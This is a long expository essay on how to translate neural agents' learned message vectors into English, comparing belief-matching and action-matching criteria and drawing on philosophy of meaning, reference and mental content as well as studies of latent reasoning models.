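
Disjointness matters because the pooled data do not record which strategy a speaker was following. Suppose half the players use a word exactly as the network uses *z*, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, while the other half use it with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Pooling them gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, which raises the divergence from *z* from zero to about 0.33 nats. The rule might then pass over a word that is a perfect translation for half the players.

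Andreas and colleagues argue that disjointness often arises naturally. Drivers may give absolute or relative coordinates, and people describing colours may distinguish them by lightness or by hue. The colour example is convincing because "dark" and "green" are different words. Disjointness seems less certain for coordinates, since a driver who types "3" could mean the third row or three squares ahead. A weaker condition requires strategies to be disjoint only within each speaker state, but the translator then recovers a context-weighted mixture of human strategies instead of a single one.

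### Words that rule something out

The direction of the KL divergence hardly affects A's score, which is 0.057 nats in our direction and would be 0.066 in reverse. Direction matters much more when a word excludes a state.

If we replace A with a word C that players use with probability 0.18 in state 1, 0.02 in state 2 and never in state 3, hearing C leads to beliefs of 0.90, 0.10 and 0. These look close to the beliefs for *z*. But *z* leaves a probability of 0.09 on state 3, which the formula divides by C's zero, so the score for C is infinite. A word that players use equally often in all three states gives the listener no information about the state, yet its score is about 0.50, so the rule chooses it over C. If the formula compared the beliefs in the opposite direction, C would score 0.095 and that word 0.57, so the rule would choose C.

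This preference makes some sense, because someone who receives C as a translation of *z* will be certain that the speaker is not in state 3, and will be wrong one time in eleven. Both formulas for translating put the original message first, so they penalise a translation severely for being more certain than the original. A translator who cared more about avoiding vagueness would reverse the order. Because the order matters, the dictionary from vectors to words need not be the reverse of the one from words to vectors.

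Fitted models seldom give a message a probability of exactly zero. Andreas and colleagues also added random noise to the network's channel, which helped smooth the probabilities of vectors. Smoothing makes the scores finite, but the amount of smoothing affects which word wins. If the model of human speech gives C a chance of one in 5,000 in state 3, C's score is about 0.32 and it beats the empty word. If the chance is one in 500,000, C's score is about 0.74 and it loses. The driving game's human messages, a little over 2,000 in total, are too few to tell these two chances apart.

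*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) compares a model's predictions using *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which would avoid the infinities. It measures how far each of two distributions is from their average, is the same in both directions, and never exceeds 0.69 nats. C scores 0.033 on this measure and the empty word scores 0.126, so the rule would prefer C. The choice of measure does not affect which messages count as exact synonyms, since both measures are zero only when the beliefs are equal. It affects only which near miss the rule prefers, but a vector may have no exact synonym among English phrases.

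### Messages that never share a state

Sometimes no state leads both the network to send *z* and a person to say *z′*. The average in *q* is then conditional on a zero-probability event, so the score is undefined. Intuitively, it should be as bad as possible, because the two messages never apply to the same situation.

Andreas and colleagues also write the score in another form, which makes the problem worse:

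$$q(z,z') \propto \sum_{x_b} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta(z,x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',x_b)) \sum_{x_a} \frac{p(z'\mid x_a)\,p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{p(z')}$$

To match the definition, the sum should be divided by the joint probability of *z* and *z′*. Dividing by $p(z')$ gives the same ranking only if the two messages are statistically independent, in which case neither would carry any information about the other. Without the correct divisor, a word can score well just because it rarely applies when *z* does.

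For example, suppose the network sends a vector with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.001 in each of the others, while people use a word D with probability 0.001 in state 1 and 0.9 in each of the others. D means almost the opposite of the vector. Under the original definition, D scores 7.46 nats and A scores 0.39, so A is the better translation. Under the second form, D scores 0.011 and A scores 0.235, so D wins, because the tiny chance of D and the vector occurring together outweighs the divergence. The sampling procedure in the paper normalises its terms before averaging them, which should prevent this, but anyone implementing the second form as written could get very bad translations.

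### When no phrase fits, or several do

The rule always returns a translation, even when no candidate matches well. It picks from a list of words and phrases that people used in the game and cannot combine them into new ones. In an example from the slides, Andreas and colleagues score "I'm done" at 0.2, "going north" at 0.5, "crossing the intersection" at 2.3 and "after you" at 9.7, so the rule picks "I'm done", which has the lowest score. If nobody had typed the first two phrases, it would pick "crossing the intersection", and a reader who saw only the translation would not know that the match was much worse.

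One possible check is to compare the winner with a message that tells the listener nothing. In the three-state game such a message scores 0.50, so B, at 0.585, is worse than no translation. When the target language has no close equivalent, such as a word for a hexagon, the message that induces the closest belief may not lead to the best action. However, a low score limits how much reward players can lose through translation.

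The opposite problem arises when two phrases with different meanings are true in exactly the same states. If every map in the driving game had its intersection on the same square, "in the intersection" and the coordinates of that square could induce the same belief every time. The criterion would then count them as synonyms unless the games also included maps with the intersection on a different square.

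Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, addressed this problem in a game where a speaker sees a collection of up to twenty objects and has to tell a listener which are targets. Any two players who always succeed will pick out the same objects in the original collection, whatever their messages mean, so Andreas and Klein also tested each message on other collections. A message meaning "red" and one meaning "round" might pick out the same objects in one collection but different objects in another.

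The UniReps paper *Neural Babel* describes a similar game with five objects at a time and 72 possible rules for choosing the targets. A translator network, trained on pairs of vectors and rules, recovered the exact rule in 38.17% of cases. Counting any rule that picked out the same objects raised the figure to 43.24%, though some of those additional rules might pick out different targets from another set of objects.

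Varying the situation can't distinguish two descriptions that are true in exactly the same possible cases. "An even number of squares from the goal" and "a number of squares from the goal that is divisible by two" are true of the same positions on any map. If players used them equally often, the criterion would treat them as the same message. That may be acceptable for a driving game, but it would matter to someone who wants to know which calculation a network performs.

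The criterion can also separate phrases that English speakers would call synonyms, because β depends on when people choose a phrase as well as on when it is true. For example, if players in a hurry prefer the shorter "dunno" to "not sure", and they hurry most near the intersection, the two phrases will induce different beliefs about where the speaker is. If synonyms had to score exactly zero, there would therefore be very few, and the definition gives no threshold for "close enough".

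### Whose belief β describes

The formula for β depends on the listener only through its observation $x_b$. Everything else comes from the game and the speaker's policy, so β doesn't depend on how any actual listener reacts. In their slides, Andreas and colleagues describe the meaning of an utterance as the distribution over states in which speakers use it, "or equivalently" the belief it induces in listeners, but the two are equivalent only for an ideal listener.

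Trained agents can be far from ideal. Lowe and colleagues distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change another agent's behaviour. They trained agents on simple matrix games and found a case of positive signalling without positive listening, in which the messages carried information about the sender's next move but had no effect on the other agent. Such messages can have a rich β even though no agent in the game responds to them.

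A receiver can also react to a message that contains no relevant information. Zhang and Emu studied language models that pass internal vectors to each other while solving problems. With the model Qwen3-4B on a set of school mathematics problems, adding the messages lowered accuracy by 1.00 percentage point. Messages taken from a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points, 5.17 more than the correct messages did. An ideal listener who knew about the swap would have ignored the wrong message, but the model did not. The estimates for the larger Qwen3-8B went in the opposite directions, so the size of the effect probably shouldn't be generalised.

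Swapping messages can also show that a receiver uses their content, without anyone translating them. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov et al., 2026) split short chains of facts between two copies of a small language model and trained a channel to carry four vectors from one to the other. The receiver answered 72.9% of questions correctly with the right message, 9.3% with a message from another example and 8.6% with no message. When the researchers changed a fact on the sender's side, the receiver gave the answer that fitted the new fact 72.9% of the time. This is strong evidence that the receiver uses the fact, but unlike β, the test requires the researchers to know beforehand which fact to change.

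Andreas and Klein used the reactions of the network's listener to compare vectors with English. They kept a vector fixed, changed the collection of objects, and recorded which objects the listener picked out. They compared its choices with those that followed from a human description of the original targets. The two sets of choices agreed on 92% of individual objects and on every object in 63% of collections. For 35% of messages, they agreed on every object in every collection. If the listener misread a vector, this method would count the misreading as part of the vector's meaning, while β would still describe the states in which the speaker sends it.

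## Meaning as use: what the listener does with the message

The vector that a car sends from the intersection makes the other car wait, so perhaps it simply means "wait". Andreas and colleagues considered this kind of view as the main alternative to their own. It holds that the meaning of a message is the behaviour it produces in a listener, written as a distribution over the listener's actions $u_b$, given the message and the listener's own observation:

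$$p(u_b \mid z_a, x_b)$$

A message's meaning can be represented by the actions it leads the listener to take, which is called a *pragmatic* representation, or by the belief β it induces, which is called a *semantic* one. Belief matching looks for the candidate that induces the closest belief, while *action matching* would look for the one that leads to the closest distribution of actions. Because those actions depend on the listener's habits, a change in the habits also changes the message's pragmatic meaning, even if the speaker carries on as before.

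### A translation that works by misleading

Andreas and colleagues use a small game to show how much the two rules can differ. One player secretly receives one of three shapes as a target and describes it to the other player, who has to pull one of two levers, marked "large" and "small", to match the target's size. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The task is to translate "hexagon" into the two-word language. The example works if the shapes are, say, a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, all equally likely.

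| Message | Belief in triangle | Belief in hexagon | Belief in octagon | Best lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0 | 1 | 0 | large |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | large |
| "many" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |

Belief matching selects "many", which leaves the listener unsure between the hexagon and one other shape. The divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. "Few" rules the hexagon out. Action matching selects "few" because it is the only word that guarantees that the listener will pull the right lever, even though the listener then believes that the target is a triangle. Andreas and colleagues remark that such a translator might have to "lie".

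A translator who lies can even do better than people who speak the two-word language truthfully. Truthful speakers succeed at most two times out of three, because "many" covers both a large shape and a small one. If listeners always pull "small" when they hear "many", a translator who renders both "triangle" and "hexagon" as "few" will get them to pull the right lever every time.

But the translation only works for this game. If the levers depended on the number of sides, "few" would send the listener to the wrong one. Action matching also makes "triangle" and "hexagon" synonyms here, since both lead to the same lever. A defender of action matching could compare messages across many games, much as the belief-induction criterion compares them across contexts. With a rational listener and every possible reward, the two accounts would agree about which messages are synonyms. This is because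 whenever two beliefs differ, we can construct a bet that the listener would accept under one and refuse under the other. With fewer games, action matching ignores any difference in belief that doesn't change the listener's action in at least one of them.

### What belief matching can cost

Andreas and colleagues chose beliefs because they wanted to help people understand a system as well as work with it. Their Proposition 1 limits how much reward the listener can lose as a result. It assumes one message, one action, a reward *r* between 0 and 1, and a listener who chooses the action with the highest expected reward given their belief. If the score *q* (the average divergence between the beliefs that a message *z* and its translation *z′* induce) is at most *D* nats, using the translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2*D*).

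The proof uses the *total variation distance* δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality relates it to the KL divergence in each context:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \beta') \ge 2\delta^2$$

Here β is the belief after the original message and β′ the belief after the translation. Averaging over contexts gives *D* ≥ 2𝔼[δ²]. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so

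$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

Next, let *u* be the best action under β, and *u′* the best action under β′. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any fixed action by at most δ. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[r(u)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\beta'}[r(u)] + \delta \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\beta'}[r(u')] + \delta \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[r(u')] + 2\delta$$

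The middle step holds because *u′* is the best action for someone who believes β′. The listener with the translation therefore loses at most 2δ in each context, and averaging over contexts gives a bound of 2√(*D*/2) = √(2*D*).

The guarantee weakens quickly as the divergence grows. In the earlier three-state game, the word A translated a vector with a divergence of 0.057 nats, which allows a loss of up to 0.34. If the listener earns 1 for guessing the state correctly, the actual loss is zero, since A and the vector both point to state 1. At 0.5 nats the permitted loss reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so the proposition no longer constrains the loss. The word B, at 0.585 nats, is past that point, and the listener who hears it would lose 0.73. "Many", at 0.69 nats, is past it too, so the proposition doesn't limit the loss in the lever game.

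The proof in the paper's appendix also has a gap, because it averages over contexts in three different ways. It averages the divergence over contexts where the network would send *z* and a person would say *z′*. It averages the rewards first over all contexts and then, in the last line, over contexts where the network sends *z*. The steps above are valid only if the weights are the same throughout.

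An invented example shows that this matters. Suppose there are two equally common maps, each with the speaker's car in the intersection half the time. The network sends *z* whenever its car is there. On the first map, people type "crossing" with probability 0.999 when in the intersection and 0.001 otherwise. On the second, they do the reverse. If we translate *z* as "crossing", *q* is only about 0.008 nats, because *z* and "crossing" almost never occur together on the second map. The proposition would then limit the loss to 0.13. But a listener guessing whether the car is in the intersection will be right on the first map and wrong on the second, for a loss of 0.50.

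Conditioning *q* on *z* alone makes the proof valid, and the score in the example rises to about 3.45 nats, far too high for any guarantee. Real drivers don't talk like this, but milder versions could arise.

In the full driving game, where the proposition's assumptions don't hold, Andreas and colleagues tested a network on translated messages from recorded human games. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the conventional method and 1.35 with random translations, compared with 1.93 for two networks sharing a code. Belief matching raised the reward slightly, but much of the loss in reward from translation remained.

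### Conventions and conceptual roles

Lewis's theory of convention starts from use but gives belief an important role. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his 1969 account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. On that account, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem, where people want to coordinate and have several plausible ways to do it. Greetings are an example, and they are arbitrary in the same way as the cars' code. Some groups shake hands and others bow, and either works if everyone in the group does the same.

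In Lewis's later account, the convention behind a language is one of truthfulness and trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being truthful in a language means uttering a sentence only if one believes what it means, and being trusting means believing what the sentences one hears mean. Schwarz points out in *Language Use Without Trust* that the 1969 version required only truthfulness. Because the later version requires the hearer to *believe* something, it is closer to belief matching than to action matching. A translator who says "few" of a hexagon has broken the convention of truthfulness, even though the listener pulls the right lever.

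Lewis's account assumes that a language already pairs sentences with meanings. The convention explains why a group counts as using that language and not another. It also requires members of the group to believe that the others conform, and this belief must give them a reason to conform too. The cars probably have no such beliefs about each other, so to apply the account to them, we would have to let training take the place of mutual expectations.

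On a conceptual-role theory, a word's meaning depends on the whole pattern of when people say it, what they infer from it, and how they act on it. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished three kinds of move. Someone who sees a tiger and says "there is a tiger" moves from the world into language. Concluding that there is a mammal is a move within language, and running away is a move from language into action.

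By this standard, each translation rule covers only part of a message's role. Action matching covers the actions a message leads to, and "few" and "hexagon" lead to the same lever. Belief matching covers the circumstances that prompt a message, since β depends on the states in which speakers send it. Neither rule covers moves from one message to another.

### Continuations as use

Moves from text to text are most of what a language model makes, and Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, used them to define meaning. They identified the meaning of a text *s*, for a given model, with the scores that the model gives to all its possible continuations. The score of a continuation *t*, made up of word-pieces $a_1$ to $a_m$, is

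$$M(t \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid s\,a_1 \ldots a_{i-1})^{1/m}$$

The exponent stops longer continuations from scoring lower merely because they are longer. Two texts mean the same to the model if every continuation has the same score after both. Otherwise, the distance between them is the average difference in log score over continuations sampled half from one text and half from the other:

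$$d(s, s') = \mathbb{E}_t\,\bigl|\log M(t \mid s) - \log M(t \mid s')\bigr|$$

Listing every possible continuation is impossible, but Liu and colleagues found that sampling 10 to 20 continuations of each text was enough to approximate the distance. Across seven sets of sentence pairs, distances from the model Falcon-7B had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with human judgements of similarity. The best competing method on the same model reached 0.48, and comparing only predictions of the next word-piece reached 0.22. A system trained specifically to compare sentences reached 0.76. The distances therefore capture much of what people mean by similarity, without anyone having to ask the model what a sentence means.

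This is an action-based account in which the action is writing more text, and it has the same difficulty with irrelevant differences in behaviour. A French sentence and its English translation will normally have continuations in different languages, so the definition treats their meanings as very different. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with pictures and captions. They added a prompt to make the continuations more alike, which raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.57 to 0.68. But someone has to choose the prompt, as with the games for action matching.

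### Replacing a vector with its definition

If meaning is use, we can test a definition by putting it in place of the word and seeing whether the listener behaves the same way. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) made such tests possible for vectors by proposing to add a new word to a language model and train only the vector that represents it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained such words in Gemma-3-4B-IT for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. Each training example paired a request for an answer of the new kind with such an answer.

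They then asked the model what each new word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's definition. They measured how much this closed the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The new words themselves closed 92% of the gap on average. Longer definitions closed 83%, but the first synonym the model offered closed only 25%.

The model sometimes gave strange synonyms, such as "lack" for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini-2.5-Flash cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words "machine-only synonyms". An action-based account implies that "lack" comes fairly close to meaning "brief" for these models, even though that translation would mislead an English speaker.

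A second model wrote the longer definitions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions, so they are weaker evidence that a model can explain its own vectors than they appear to be. For the word that made Gemma use "like" more often, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the second model may have drawn on the style of Gemma's answers rather than what they said about the word. The test also measures only the behaviour that the researchers were trying to produce. For example, the definition of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, meaning that it made the answers more wrong than the training examples. But it described random strings of characters and refusals to engage, which are different from wrong answers. A definition could also score 100% on length and still change the tone or accuracy of the answers.

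### Information that the listener doesn't use

A substitution test works only if the listener responds to the message, and recent work on latent reasoning shows that a listener can easily fail to. At each step, a latent reasoning model feeds an internal vector back into itself instead of writing words, as an ordinary reasoning model would. We can treat these vectors as messages from the model to its own later steps.

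In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied small models using two designs, Coconut and CODI, that produced six reasoning vectors before answering. They stopped the reasoning early and checked whether the answer changed. On logic puzzles about which categories something belongs to, the models rarely needed any of the vectors to reach their final answers, while models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. On arithmetic problems, the latent models did need some of their vectors.

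For the arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into the ten vocabulary items it most resembled and searched these for the correct working. One problem required calculating 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, and 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the right order. Treating numbers given in the question as already found, they found a complete correct working for 65% to 93% of the problems that the model answered correctly, depending on the model. They found workings taken at random from other problems in at most 8% of cases, so chance matches alone do not explain the results.

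They caution that finding the steps doesn't prove that the model used them. They also found a correct working for 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong, although a different, incorrect working was more prominent in those cases. Someone reading the vectors could have solved some problems that the model got wrong.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed the vectors altogether from models based on GPT-2. For comparison, they included a model whose extra steps used fixed, learned vectors with nothing fed back, and a version of Coconut trained in a disrupted order.

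| Model | Puzzles, with vectors | Puzzles, without | Arithmetic, with vectors | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed vectors | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, disrupted training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The last row shows that asking whether a model uses its vectors is too simple, because vectors can influence a model's output even when they make it less accurate. This version of Coconut did better at arithmetic without its vectors. But when Aswal and colleagues gave it a different problem and restored the vectors from the original one, its output moved strongly back towards the original answer. The model with fixed vectors also showed several of the patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of step-by-step latent reasoning.

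A model's accuracy can also depend on having a vector but not on the vector's content. *CALR* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model called RoT fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when researchers removed or randomised its latent vectors. Accuracy was 0.42 with vectors from a different problem and 0.43 with a constant replacement. The paper calls the vectors "interchangeable control signals". *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that reason about images and found that, in every test, at least one uninformative replacement left accuracy roughly the same.

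In their formal definition of positive listening, Lowe and colleagues compare a listener's behaviour after a message with its behaviour after a vector of zeros. RoT would probably count as listening by that definition, because it fails without its vectors. Their measure of the *causal influence of communication* compares messages with each other instead. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_z p(z \mid x_a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(u_b \mid z, x_b) \,\|\, \bar p(u_b \mid x_b)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

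where $\bar p$ is the average of the listener's action distributions over the messages that the speaker might send in that situation. This measures how much the choice of message affects the action. But if the speaker always sends the same message in a given situation, the formula gives zero however closely the listener attends to it. Swapping in messages from other situations, as in the tests of RoT, avoids this problem.

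These results separate the two accounts of meaning more sharply than the hexagon does. Vectors that reliably vary with the problem differ in β, but RoT's vectors would count as near-synonyms under action matching, because exchanging them makes little difference. Someone can therefore use β to learn what information a model has available, but would have to intervene to find out what drives its answer. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their vectors may be unusually readable because training included written solutions.

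### Objections from norms and context

Schlangen objects that regular use is not enough for meaning, because words also have standards of correct use. Suppose someone says "there is a tiger" after glimpsing an oversized tabby cat. Other people can correct the speaker, who can accept or dispute the correction. Schlangen calls this taking part in norms, as opposed to merely conforming to them. A system that has learned to label pictures the way people do only conforms to the norms.

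The objection is serious for action matching. If the listener in the lever game started pulling "small" on hearing "few", we would want to say that it had misunderstood. But if the meaning of "few" is whatever the listener does, the word has changed its meaning. A defender might appeal to training as the missing standard, since the wrong lever earns no reward, but the reward depends only on the lever. Calling a hexagon "few" earns the full reward, so we can't use the reward to show that the description was false.

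Schlangen also considers the reply that a sufficiently accurate system would be indistinguishable from one that takes part in norms. He answers that this assumes a single correct set of norms, when norms can conflict. Biologists class tomatoes as fruit, for example, but in 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether they were vegetables for tax purposes. His answer is weaker against the cars, which share one policy and have nobody to dispute it with, than against a language model that has learned from many people who disagree.

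A different objection is that use leaves meaning undetermined unless we include the context. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, express this with an equation for the uncertainty *H* about a speaker's intended meaning *M*, given only the utterance *U*:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once we know the context *C*. The second is the uncertainty that the context resolves and the words alone can't. In the shape game, hearing "many" leaves one bit of uncertainty, between the hexagon and the octagon. If the listener can also see that the target is large, that bit disappears.

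Cheng and Cotterell use the equation to calculate an upper limit on how often any method can recover the intended meaning from the words. They tested this on about 905,000 short lines of Mandarin television subtitles, a fifth of which omit a pronoun that viewers can work out from the scene. Reading the pronoun when it is there and guessing "I" when it isn't gives the right answer 85% of the time. They estimated the upper limit at about 93%, and using the internal vectors of six language and vision-language models did little better than the simple rule.

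This is a good objection to defining a sentence's meaning by its continuations alone, as Liu and colleagues did. It is weaker against β or action matching, since both include the listener's observation $x_b$. Action matching does well with one of Cheng and Cotterell's own examples, taken from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and means that someone should bring one. On a building site, the listener's response of fetching a slab captures that meaning better than the dictionary definition of the word does. But $x_b$ has to include the context that the meaning depends on. If the meaning of a message depends on what the two players agreed ten moves ago, a formula that includes only the listener's current view won't capture it.

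## Reference and causation: what the message is about

A word's reference can depend on things that neither speaker nor listener could see, remember or describe. Putnam (1975) argued for this in *The meaning of 'meaning'* with an imaginary planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets called their liquid "water" and would have described it the same way. Yet if a traveller from Earth had pointed at a river on Twin Earth and said "that's water", they would have been wrong. The word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even though nothing in the speakers' minds accounted for the difference.

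Saul Kripke gave a related account of names. Someone names a person or thing, the name passes along a chain of speakers, and each later use refers to the person or thing originally named, even if the speaker has false beliefs about it. Kripke added that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

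Philosophers call such accounts *externalist* because they make reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker. They are a problem for the belief-induction criterion because two listeners might receive messages about different things and still form beliefs that match in every respect they could describe.

### Do a language model's words refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a model's lack of direct contact with people or water doesn't by itself prevent its words from referring to them, because people successfully use many words for things they have never encountered. They imagine Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article stating that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. When Luke texts this sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. His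 only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but the name still refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything, because their marks would have no such connection to Peano.

A language model's training text has the same kind of history as Luke's article. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the important question is therefore whether the model belongs to a speech community, and they don't claim to settle it. They accept that a speaker may need an implicit intention to use words as the community does, as we assume children have, and they leave open whether models can have one. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. This is good evidence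 that reference doesn't require contact with the world, but Izzy is a person and presumably has intentions, so the example doesn't help us decide whether a model can have them.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that the argument covers only a narrow class of words, mainly names and terms for natural kinds such as water. A causal history of "democracy" has no obvious object to lead back to, and "here" needs a speaker with a location. Baggio and Murphy also hold that reference depends on the models of the world in people's heads. The ants' trail and Luke's text give a reader the same data, and the difference is in the reader, who suspects an intention behind the text. They repeat a slogan from the 1950s that people, not words, refer.

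This internalist view fits better with an account based on induced belief, but Baggio and Murphy recognise a problem with it. If a model's "Peano" refers to nobody, then an error in its biography of Peano is an error only under some reader's interpretation. They suggest treating the characters that a model plays, rather than the model itself, as possible members of the linguistic community. Their position is also somewhat unstable, because they begin by accepting the externalist argument for names and natural-kind terms but later deny that a model's words refer at all.

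In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history isn't enough to determine what it refers to. History may explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, which nobody on Earth has encountered, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen. If we appeal to chemists' usage, we have to say which of their uses count, because a chemist who asks for a warm water bath is less particular about the contents than one who is studying isotopes. Ostertag concludes that models' words could refer if models can have intentions to refer, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other people's usage. He doubts that either condition holds.

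Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain reference without appealing to intentions. Their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* adapts externalism to machines, and one of its principles is that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that a model has one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If a famous boxer is the vector's dominant source, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. A model does look up the same vector for a given piece of text at its input, but activations in later layers also depend on the surrounding words, so the objection is weaker there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other objection, that most effects do not represent their causes, is harder to answer.

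Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's outputs have no meaning, because meaning requires intentions that models lack. One of their examples is awkward for any account that defines meaning by the listener's beliefs. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's the kind of bat used in sports, so they take her to mean that kind. They form a true belief, but most of us would judge that what Sita said was false.

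They also explain why meaningless outputs are useful. Readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text, and the *ersatz meaning* they give it often leads them to true beliefs. If this is right, belief matching preserves ersatz meaning, and that meaning may be all that someone translating a vector needs.

The disagreement continues. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that training data may connect a model's words to earlier human uses, but argues that this connection doesn't fully describe the model's relation to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports one reply to sceptics, which is that we should settle the matter by studying models' internal representations. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers thought that training on text alone could be enough for some real understanding of language.

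All of this concerns English words, which people used for centuries before any model did. The cars' vectors have no history before training, so if their causes give them a meaning, those causes must be part of the training.

### Causes, errors and functions

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever always causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains Jerry Fodor's objection with the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. We would say her belief is false. But because a fox has now caused a belief of this type, the theory implies that such beliefs mean "a cat or a small fox", which makes this one true. In the same way, the cause of each apparent mistake becomes part of the content. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

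A causal theory also has to specify which cause a state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that the causal path from a dog to someone's brain state includes reflected light and an image on the retina, and that it is unclear why the state should represent the dog instead of one of these.

Measuring how much information a state carries doesn't show whether the state is in error. *Use and usability* (2026) considers someone wearing prisms that shift the view sideways, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person misperceives where the object is, but their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

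Under Fred Dretske's strict definition of information, a state *indicates* a condition only if the condition holds and its probability, given the state, is 1 under suitable background circumstances. A state therefore cannot indicate falsely. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since a state can fail to perform its function.

Dretske saw a difficulty with certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north. This leads them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim upwards and die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. He suggested that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing could represent the more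 distant condition, in this case the mud, but philosophers dispute whether this works.

Fodor's own solution relies on a one-way dependence between causal links, not on functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates it to 1987, with a refinement in 1990. Foxes cause Joan's cat beliefs only because cats do. If cats stopped causing them, foxes would stop too, but cats would go on causing them even if foxes stopped. On Fodor's account, the beliefs are therefore about cats.

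Ruth Millikan's theory explains a signal's content by how its receiver uses it. It treats every representation as a message from a *producer* to a *consumer*, both shaped by natural selection or learning to cooperate. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed at its job in the same way past consumers did. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving has helped beavers survive when there was danger. Similarly, the internal signal that makes a frog snap at a small dark moving thing means frog food, because snapping helped past frogs by getting them food. An unreliable signal can still have content, provided it has been right often enough for the consumer to benefit.

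### What an ideal listener's belief depends on

The ideal listener of the belief-induction criterion knows the speaker's policy and applies Bayes' rule. With $x_a$ for the speaker's state, $x_b$ for the listener's own observation and $z_a$ for the message, the resulting belief β comes entirely from one joint distribution:

$$p(x_a, x_b, z_a) = p(z_a \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)$$

The belief β depends only on how often each combination of state, context and message occurs. If those frequencies stay the same, we could change the speaker's intentions, the way the network acquired its policy, or even whether anyone receives the message, without changing β.

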